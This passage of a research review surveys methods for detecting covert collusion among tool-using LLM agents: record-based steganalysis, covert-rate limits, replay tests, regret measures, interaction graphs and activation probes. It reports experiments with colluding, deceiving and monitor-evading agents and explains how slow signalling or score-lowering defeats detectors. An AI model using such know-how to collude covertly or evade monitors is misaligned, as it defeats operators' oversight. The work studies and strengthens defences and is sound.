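The operator of a marketplace used by several firms often has only the external record. This contains the agents' messages, their times, and their tool calls, such as submitting a bid or searching a database. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem designs a detector for this record, which combines five kinds of evidence:

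- mutual information between agents' outputs and an outcome, such as who wins each contract, over many runs;
- a permutation test, which checks whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be if their names were shuffled;
- departures from the wording that is normal in the context;
- patterns in the timing of messages and actions;
- patterns in the order and content of tool calls.

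The permutation test, like J-PACT, assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. A supplier that wins often because its costs are low would break this assumption.

A classifier combines the five measurements into one score. Ghanem would train it on simulated episodes with known colluders and test it on signalling methods not used in training. The detector therefore needs labels, although it does not require access to the agents' internals.

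Ghanem would use honest control episodes to set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. The 0.1% rate needs at least 999 of these episodes.

The planned tests cover procurement auctions, peer review and software development, with up to 16 agents. The August 2026 manuscript contains only placeholder results, so nobody yet knows how well this detector works.

### The covert-rate limit

Ghanem also argues that agents can escape any test of the record if they coordinate slowly enough. The first part of the argument is a standard proof. Let δ be the *total variation distance* between honest and colluding records, which is the largest difference that any event can have in probability between the two. Raising an alarm is one such event. Recall can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate α by at most δ:

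recall ≤ α + δ ≤ α + √(ε/2).

Here ε is the relative entropy between the two kinds of record, measured with natural logarithms. The second step follows from Pinsker's inequality. If ε is 0.005, no test of that record with a false-alarm rate of 1% can have a recall above 6%.

The second part concerns the *covert rate*, the amount of secret information that colluders pass in each round. Passing more information generally makes their behaviour less normal, which raises ε. Ghanem concludes that there is some rate below which no test does much better than guessing. Access to more tools should raise this rate, because colluders can spread the same information over more kinds of action and keep each one closer to normal. (Ghanem writes that tools lower the rate, but the argument implies the opposite.)

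This second part is less rigorous than the first, because it depends on how closely secrecy and the covert rate are linked. A monitor that reads only messages may be worse off than Ghanem suggests. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* that two agents with a shared secret can communicate through messages that have the same distribution as innocent ones, so a monitor that reads only those messages can't do better than guessing. Colluders may also need only one to three bits per round to agree on a winner.

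However, the limit applies to a particular record, and a longer or fuller record can contain more evidence. If 200 independent episodes each have an ε of 0.005, these sum to 1, and the maximum possible recall rises from 6% to about 72%. Ghanem therefore proposes linking an agent's records across sessions.

The actions that make collusion profitable may also reveal it. Suppose A and B, the bidders who never quote the same price, arrange their bids through undetectable messages. On every contract, exactly one of them still quotes low. The probability of this pattern over five contracts is 100% if they are colluding and about 3% if they are honest, so δ is about 97% and the limit offers them almost no protection. A monitor that received only A's bids would have none of this evidence, because the pattern is visible only when both bidders' quotes are compared.

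### Replaying a message to a partner and an outsider

A monitor that can rerun an agent can collect evidence that isn't in the record. Denamganaï proposes testing whether an agent's suspected partner responds to the exact wording of that agent's messages. The monitor takes a logged prompt that the partner received, rewords the agent's message in it without changing the meaning, and compares the partner's actions under the two versions. It then repeats the test with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

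The measure is the total variation distance between the partner's actions under the two versions, minus the same distance for the outsider. For example, if rewording cuts the partner's chance of lowering its price from 80% to 20%, the distance is 0.6. If the outsider lowers its price 30% of the time under both versions, its distance is 0 and the measure is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the difference that random variation between replies would produce.

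In a simulated market, two sellers had a private code that depended on wording. The gap was between 0.48 and 0.59 in the three conditions with the code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three without it, including sellers with a shared financial interest but no code. A language model given only the sending seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. Given every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten honest markets, because honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

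Simple text filters can also miss messages between agents. When Murtuza searched the German wiki that AI agents had used as a message board, a list of ordinary communication words such as "message" and "reply" matched only 33 of 13,692 edits. A list based on the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay" and "cohort", matched 4,320.

The replay test needs no labels or activations, but it needs the partner's private prompts. In Denamganaï's experiment, those prompts contained the instructions for the code, and the partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 turns sampled from the main code condition. An auditor could have read the prompts and notes instead of running the test. The test would be more useful if the private notes were hard to interpret, or if a firm ran the replays itself and shared only the result. It also can't detect codes that depend on meaning, or collusion that needs no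 messages. The reported gaps are averages over ten markets, so they don't establish the test's recall for a single market.

### Regret and interaction graphs

Another approach is to measure who benefited. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies cooperative tasks where the auditor knows the reward for every combination of actions. An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have obtained by changing its own action while everyone else kept theirs. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected group. If two suspects have regrets of 1 and 3, and two other agents have regrets of 6 and 8, the advantage is 7 − 2 = 5.

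This can reveal collusion that leaves the group's total performance unchanged. In a simulated hospital system, some coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed close to normal.

Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but a language model that judged the conversations gave a clearly higher collusion score in only two. The rise in 11 models is weak evidence of collusion, because if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 11 models would show a rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Across models, the advantage and the judge's score were slightly negatively correlated, so reading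 conversations is a poor substitute for measuring what agents do.

Colosseum assumes that the auditor already knows which agents to suspect. Without that knowledge, an auditor could in principle sort the agents by regret and look for the largest size-adjusted gap, but some honest agents will have low regret because they were lucky or had an easier role.

In a competitive market, by contrast, high regret may be a sign of collusion. A seller has high regret when it keeps its price high even though a cut would be profitable. A regulator needs to know the seller's costs to calculate this regret. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) suggest that a regulator who knows very little about those costs may be unable to detect prices above the competitive level.

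*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of interactions instead. It builds a graph with agents and tools as nodes, and messages and tool calls as links. A monitoring agent checks each node and link against security rules, and compares longer paths through the graph with a library of known attacks. In an email assistant, the attacks followed the same paths as normal work, so the monitor also had to examine the content of messages and tool calls.

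He and colleagues describe detecting attacks on that assistant and on a general-purpose system called Magentic-One. These case studies are weak evidence about collusion because they involve injected attacks rather than secret agreements between agents, and they give no detection rates. *BlindGuard* (2025) also uses a graph, but learns to find malicious agents without examples of attacks.

### Detection across organisations

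The methods differ in who could realistically run them:

| Method | What the centre pools | What it tests | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT, by Molinari and Bettineschi | Every agent's activations | Concepts that a pair shares beyond the group | A company that runs all the agents on one model |
| Monitor by Kaur and colleagues | Internal states passed between agents, and the receiver's likely actions | Whether an exchange is unusual and influential | A platform that hosts the models |
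| Detector by Ghanem | Messages, tool calls and timing | Odd behaviour, and relations between agents and outcomes | A marketplace operator |
| Replay test by Denamganaï | Logged prompts and replayed actions | Whether one agent responds to another's wording | The partner's owner, or an auditor with its prompts and model |
| Colosseum, by Nakamura and colleagues | Actions and the rewards for each combination | The gap in regret between suspects and others | An auditor who knows the rewards and the suspects |
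| SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues | Messages and tool calls | Odd nodes and links, and known attack paths | The operator of the whole system |

When agents belong to competing firms, the marketplace operator is the natural fusion centre because it already has everyone's bids or prices. Reid and colleagues suggest that it look for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce each other, and correlated changes in supply or demand. These tests can work even when the agents never communicate. Reid and colleagues also recommend requiring firms to share their own monitors' findings as a condition of participation, since a voluntary scheme would be least attractive to firms that profit from collusion.

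An alarm may still be difficult to investigate because each firm's records cover only its own systems, and the operator may be unable to match a message in one log with an action in another. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of agent identities and signed logs that investigators can join. Stable identities would also let evidence accumulate across sessions, as Ghanem suggests.

The operator also has to allow for common causes, such as the shared training data and similar models that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) mentions. It can't freely rerun other firms' agents to measure the effect of these causes. But Reid and colleagues recommend testing participants' agents together in a simulation, which could supply the honest control episodes needed to set a threshold. The threshold would be reliable only if the agents behaved the same way in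 the real market as in the simulation.

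## What collusion detectors respond to

A fusion rule is limited by the local signal it combines. Suppose a probe gives a score of 3 to every agent that has secret instructions to collude, and 0 to every other agent. Adding the scores, taking the largest or scanning for the best-fitting group would then separate instructed groups from uninstructed ones perfectly. But none of these rules could distinguish two instructed agents that colluded from two that refused, because all four would score 3.

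In the committee task by Rose and colleagues, probes separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But every colluder is instructed to collude and no honest agent is, so the result doesn't show whether the probes detect collusion or the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refuse the instructions to collude, and concluded that the probes mostly detect the instructions.

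### When the instruction and the behaviour coincide

The same problem affects probes for deception in a single model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train them. Researchers feed the model the same factual statement after either an honest or a dishonest system prompt, then train a probe to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how closely such a label matches actual lying. Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and the model lies in a share h of trials under the honest prompt and a share d under the deceptive one. The labels "had the deceptive prompt" and "lied" then agree in a share

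½[(1 − h) + d]

of trials. If h is 5% and d is 60%, they agree 77.5% of the time, and the other trials can show which label the probe has learned. If the model lies whenever the prompt asks for it and never otherwise, the labels always agree and no such trials exist. In the game studied there, probes trained on the prompt label did not rank actual lying consistently.

Collusion data can have the same defect. In the current version of their benchmark, Rose and colleagues dropped 14 of 50 collusion runs because the colluders did not both vote for their target or showed no sign of coordinating. This made the labels cleaner but removed the cases that could have shown whether the probe was detecting collusion or the instruction to collude.

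As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied the names, motives and style of instruction, and put the instruction to collude only in the system prompt, so that all four agents received the same final request. But a model's activations depend on its whole context, including the system prompt. The researchers also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it performed at chance. That rules out some artefacts, but the collusion probe could still be detecting the instruction to collude, since neither half of the honest agents had that instruction. The researchers acknowledge that they can't directly verify what the probe detects.

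### Adding agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. The agents discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a target option. In each episode, between one agent and all but one can receive an extra instruction:

| Episode type | What the selected agents receive | Episodes |
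|---|---|---|
| Collusion | A secret motive, an instruction to steer the vote and, if they have partners, a private channel | 1,000 |
| Refusal | The same, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 |
| Honest coordination | An honest motive and a private channel | 600 |
| Open preference or pressure | A reason to favour the target that the whole group can know about | 300 |
| Lone deception | The collusion instruction, but no partners | 300 |
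| Control | Nothing | 700 |
| Free choice | The collusion instruction, plus a note that the decision is theirs | 900 |

In another 200 episodes, committee members are free to choose whether to coordinate honestly. The paper gives a total of 2,500 committee episodes, but the types it lists add up to 4,300. A second task has 1,476 episodes in which colluders try to get a review board to approve a flawed code change.

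The refusers refused in 681 of 706 private replies. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings that were not in its training data. They added these controls after a first version of the benchmark proved too easy. A probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on that version, but it gave failed attempts the same high scores as successful ones and flagged every "colluder" that had no partner.

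### Reading the votes

A detector can look much better than it is when it is tested after the vote. An attempt counts as successful if every colluder votes for the target, so a rule that flags any group with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. Two language models that judged the public conversation also did worse before the vote, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

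In code review, honest boards also sometimes approve flawed code. The vote rule still has an AUROC of 0.98 there, but its recall is only 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman say that the original committee benchmark has the same leak. This is less clear from the current version, because Rose and colleagues describe averaging activations over the three rounds of discussion before the vote. They use the final round on their other tasks, and on the committee task they still keep only the attempts in which both colluders voted for the target.

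The remaining comparisons on Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark use scores from before the vote and include failed attempts.

### Reading the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman compared three probes that differ only in their training examples. The published probe follows Rose and colleagues' method and learns to separate colluders from honest agents in the same runs. The hard-negative probe also learns from innocent agents that resemble colluders, including agents that refused to join the scheme. The decision probe learns only from agents that were free to join or refuse, and it learns to separate those that joined from those that refused.

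| Test | Published probe | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, joiners against refusers with a free choice | Not reported | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Recall for groups at a 1% false-alarm rate | 6% | 86% | 45% |

The published probe has an AUROC of 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. The hard-negative probe scores 1.00, but it could be detecting the extra note in the refusers' context. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context, then recomputed the activations for the same public messages. Only the agents' own replies then differed, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

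The fall was smaller elsewhere, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with the larger Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which could themselves lower its accuracy. However, the decision probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 after the same change, so the removal doesn't destroy all the evidence.

A comparison without any removal supports the same conclusion. The hard-negative probe flagged 59% of cases in which colluders made no private deal and did not vote for the target, compared with 90% when colluders acted and 5% for refusers. When used as a live alarm, the probe usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived.

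In the usual test, which compares colluders with uninstructed agents, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size had an AUROC of 0.883 without any activations. Its AUROC was 0.542 when colluders were compared with refusers. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests of probes for malicious text inserted into an agent's input. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications, but this fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the comparison was with copies of the same conversations without the inserted text. The probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 on that comparison, so they had also learned something about the inserted text.

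An instruction detector can still be useful even when a monitor can read the prompts, because an operator may not know that an attacker has inserted an instruction. The hard-negative probe also detects instructions in unfamiliar words better than a word-count classifier does. The probe caught 86% of attempts, while the classifier, which read the agents' prompts and private messages, caught 49%.

### AcMAS and distance from normal activations

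Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use a detector that needs no trained probe. Their system, AcMAS, averages the final-layer activations of normal agents to make a prototype, after scaling each list of activations to the same length. For a new agent with scaled activations h and a prototype μ, the suspicion score is

δ = 1 − h · μ,

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set at 0.12.

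The detector was tested on agents with misleading prompts, manipulated tool outputs or false memories. Recall was 92% to 95%, with a false-alarm rate of 4% to 7%. The paper also reports that compromised agents' activations are closer to each other than to those of normal agents, and attributes this to malicious reasoning that spreads through messages. The detector doesn't use this similarity, since it tests each agent separately. A shared attack could also produce the similarity without any spread, by putting similar text into several agents' contexts.

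Mohsin and Rahman re-implemented the detector because its code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of agents with no extra instruction. Its AUROC was 0.93 for distinguishing colluders from agents with no extra instruction, but only 0.57 for distinguishing colluders from refusers.

These results don't contradict the original tests, which were about compromised agents rather than collusion. An operator would probably want an alarm when an attacker has inserted an instruction, even if the agent refuses to follow it. Alarms about the honest coordinators are harder to justify, because nothing malicious had happened to them.

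### What a reader of the conversation could find

Probes also look better when the competing monitor reads only public messages and those messages contain little evidence. No colluder argued for the target in public before the vote in 57% of committee attempts and 52% of code review attempts.

To estimate how well a reader could do, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. They then trained a classifier on every member's public position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the hard-negative probe. On code review, the figures were 36% and 87%.

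The probe's lead is therefore weak evidence that text monitors miss suspicious content, since the text often contains none. The classifier measures only which option people support, so a reader might learn more from tone or phrasing. But text classifiers and language models that could use those clues also did poorly, with recall of 10% to 25%.

The attempts without public arguments also succeeded less often. By Mohsin and Rahman's figures, about 14% of them succeeded, compared with 78% of those in which a colluder argued for the target. An operator who wants to prevent bad decisions may therefore care less about missing attempts without arguments, but one who wants to find compromised agents would care about missing either kind.

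### Evidence of decisions and goals

The decision probe gives the best evidence that activations contain information beyond the instruction. Every agent in its training data had the same prompt, so the prompt could not distinguish agents that colluded from those that refused. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on free choices in unfamiliar scenarios, and could still separate the two groups to some extent after Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction.

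It is still a weak monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 19% of attempts when trained on free choices alone, and 45% when its training examples also included several kinds of honest agent. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement rather than secrecy or harm. Increasing the number of joiner examples from 160 to 674 raised recall only from 10% to 14%.

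Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on uninstructed deception, which the model chose itself, had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. On uninstructed deception, probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.918, against 0.981 for probes trained on uninstructed deception. When probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, those trained on instructed deception correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. Uninstructed examples may therefore be better training data, though the study tested only one model and used another language model to label uninstructed deception.

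Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents a collusive goal through training instead of an instruction. They fine-tuned one version of the model on replies from agents that had acted on a collusion instruction, with that instruction deleted from the context, and a comparison version on replies from honest coordinators. They then gave every agent an honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, the agents with the implanted goal voted for the target 96% of the time, and the comparison agents never did.

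The hard-negative probe separated implanted agents from agents with honest fine-tuning at an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. A text classifier trained on the same episodes reached 0.807. When Mohsin and Rahman kept only public messages sent before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, the probes still reached 0.991 and 0.891.

So the hard-negative probe responds to more than an instruction in the prompt. It may respond to a goal that the agent holds and has not rejected, which is how Mohsin and Rahman interpret their results. Another experiment fits this view. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude.

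The evidence that the probe detects a goal is not conclusive. Fine-tuning on colluders' replies could leave traces of their style as well as their aim, and the probe might be detecting the style. The implanted agents also voted openly for the target, so the test covers only a narrow kind of hidden goal.

### Groups of different sizes and the names of colluders

With the hard-negative probe, the choice of fusion rule has a modest effect on recall:

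| Fusion rule | Recall over all attempts | Recall for groups of two to seven | Overlap with the true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 86% | 82–95% | Names only one agent |
| Sum of positive log likelihood ratios | 85% | 82–95% | 0.92 |
| Size-adjusted gap | 76% | 70–91% | 1.00 |

The overlap is the number of agents in both the named group and the true one, divided by the number in either. If a detector names A, B and C when only A and B are colluding, the overlap is 2/3.

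The split rule assumes exactly two colluders, so it works best for pairs and fails for larger groups. With eight agents, the size-adjusted gap is weakest for seven colluders, probably because only one honest agent is left for comparison. A given shift in the colluders' scores produces an average gap statistic about a third smaller for seven colluders than for four. A lone deceiver is the hardest to detect overall.

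These differences are small beside those between the three probes, whose recall with the highest-score rule ranged from 6% to 86%.

Rose and colleagues also tried groups of eight, with two, three or four colluders. On the card game, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the unfamiliar tasks in their Transfer set, the AUROC of a classifier that pools all the agents' activations improved from 0.64 with two colluders to 0.74 with four. The split rule's AUROC rose from 0.58 with two to 0.68 with three, then fell to 0.56 with four. Rose and colleagues suggest that rules based on differences between agents work best when the colluders are a clear minority.

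An overlap of 1.00 means that the size-adjusted gap identified the listed colluders almost without error, but the list contains the agents that received the instruction. If A and B receive it and B does nothing, a probe that detects the instruction flags both and gets a perfect score. An automatic check found that colluders had not acted in about 15% of collusion runs. Mohsin and Rahman therefore attribute the exact identification mostly to the probe's ability to find instructed agents. An investigator should treat the flagged agents as suspects and look for evidence of what each of them did.

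### What this implies for pooled and similarity-based methods

Mohsin and Rahman did not test refusers against classifiers that pool all the agents' activations, or against measures of similarity between agents. Both methods could plausibly have the same problem.

Rose and colleagues train their pooled classifier on whole runs with and without collusion. The instruction appears in every colluding run and no honest one, so the classifier can learn to detect it. The classifier's sorting step also relies on the probe's scores.

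Similarity-based methods may flag two agents that share a secret instruction even if both refuse to follow it, because the instruction itself can make their activations unusually similar. J-PACT could make this mistake too, even though it needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that a pair shares and the rest of the group lacks, and the activations of two refusers might both represent concealment or refusal while those of the other agents represent only the case. Running J-PACT on the refusal episodes would show how often this happens.

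Tests on actions are less vulnerable because an instruction alone doesn't trigger them. If A and B, the bidders who never quote the same price, had ignored their instructions to alternate, their prices would match about half the time, and there would be no alternation for a test to detect. Such a test can still raise a false alarm when an innocent common cause produces the same pattern as collusion.

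Rose and colleagues' tests in which agents were not told to collude help only slightly in comparing the methods. In one, two agents had to approve each other's work but could not exchange enough information to check it properly. At least one agent was counted as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three methods based on probe scores performed at chance, while the average similarity between agents' activations had an AUROC of 0.64 and the pooled classifier 0.73. Full activations might therefore contain evidence that the instructed probe misses. But Rose and colleagues were unsure whether the agents had colluded or merely judged badly, and the pattern did not recur in a second test. The split rule did best in that test, with an AUROC of 0.74, but only four agents misbehaved.

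Mohsin and Rahman's probe also performed at chance on episodes where agents colluded without being instructed to. A simple word classifier reached 0.89 on the same episodes because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

### Thresholds on new wordings and tasks

Mohsin and Rahman found that honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected when the instructions used unfamiliar wording, so a threshold set on familiar wordings was too low. When they set the threshold on a wording kept out of the probe's training data, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% for a target of 1% and 5.6% for a target of 5%.

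Changing the task caused a similar problem. A probe trained on committees had an AUROC of 0.994 on code review, and one trained on code review had 0.966 on committees. But thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% and 4.0%, respectively. The operator can correct the thresholds with honest runs of the new task, without any examples of collusion.

The implanted goals caused a larger shift. At its old threshold, the hard-negative probe flagged every run with an implanted goal, but also 21% of runs with honest fine-tuning and 28% of those with the unmodified model. The decision probe flagged none of the honest runs, but it flagged only 14% of those with an implanted goal. Both probes had AUROCs above 0.9 on this test.

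When Mohsin and Rahman reran the original benchmark's code on its Transfer tasks, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and caught 17% to 23% of collusion without a false alarm. But there were at most 36 honest runs, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 36 independent runs.

### Agents that know about the monitor

Scores can also shift when agents know they are being monitored. Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states. With the threshold unchanged, recall fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade detection. Honest agents' scores fell too, so false alarms dropped almost to zero. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

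AUROC can miss this because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose honest scores average 0 and colluders' scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 75%. If a warning lowers every score by 0.5, recall falls to 57% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%, but the ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.98.

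Das, Ponde and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, the follow-up study that Rose and colleagues mention.

In an appendix, Rose and colleagues report a smaller experiment in which they told every agent that it was being evaluated. The agents still colluded. Average AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.83 for the highest score, from 0.89 to 0.82 for the split rule and from 0.85 to 0.78 for the pooled classifier. It rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for average similarity. They don't report recall at a fixed threshold for this experiment, so a general shift in scores could have gone unnoticed.

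Resetting the threshold works only if honest agents' scores fall along with the colluders'. If only the colluders suspect that someone is monitoring them, or learn to lower their own scores, the operator would see no reason in new honest runs to change the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman's agents tried to evade the probe only because their prompts told them to, and agents trained to evade it could be harder to catch.
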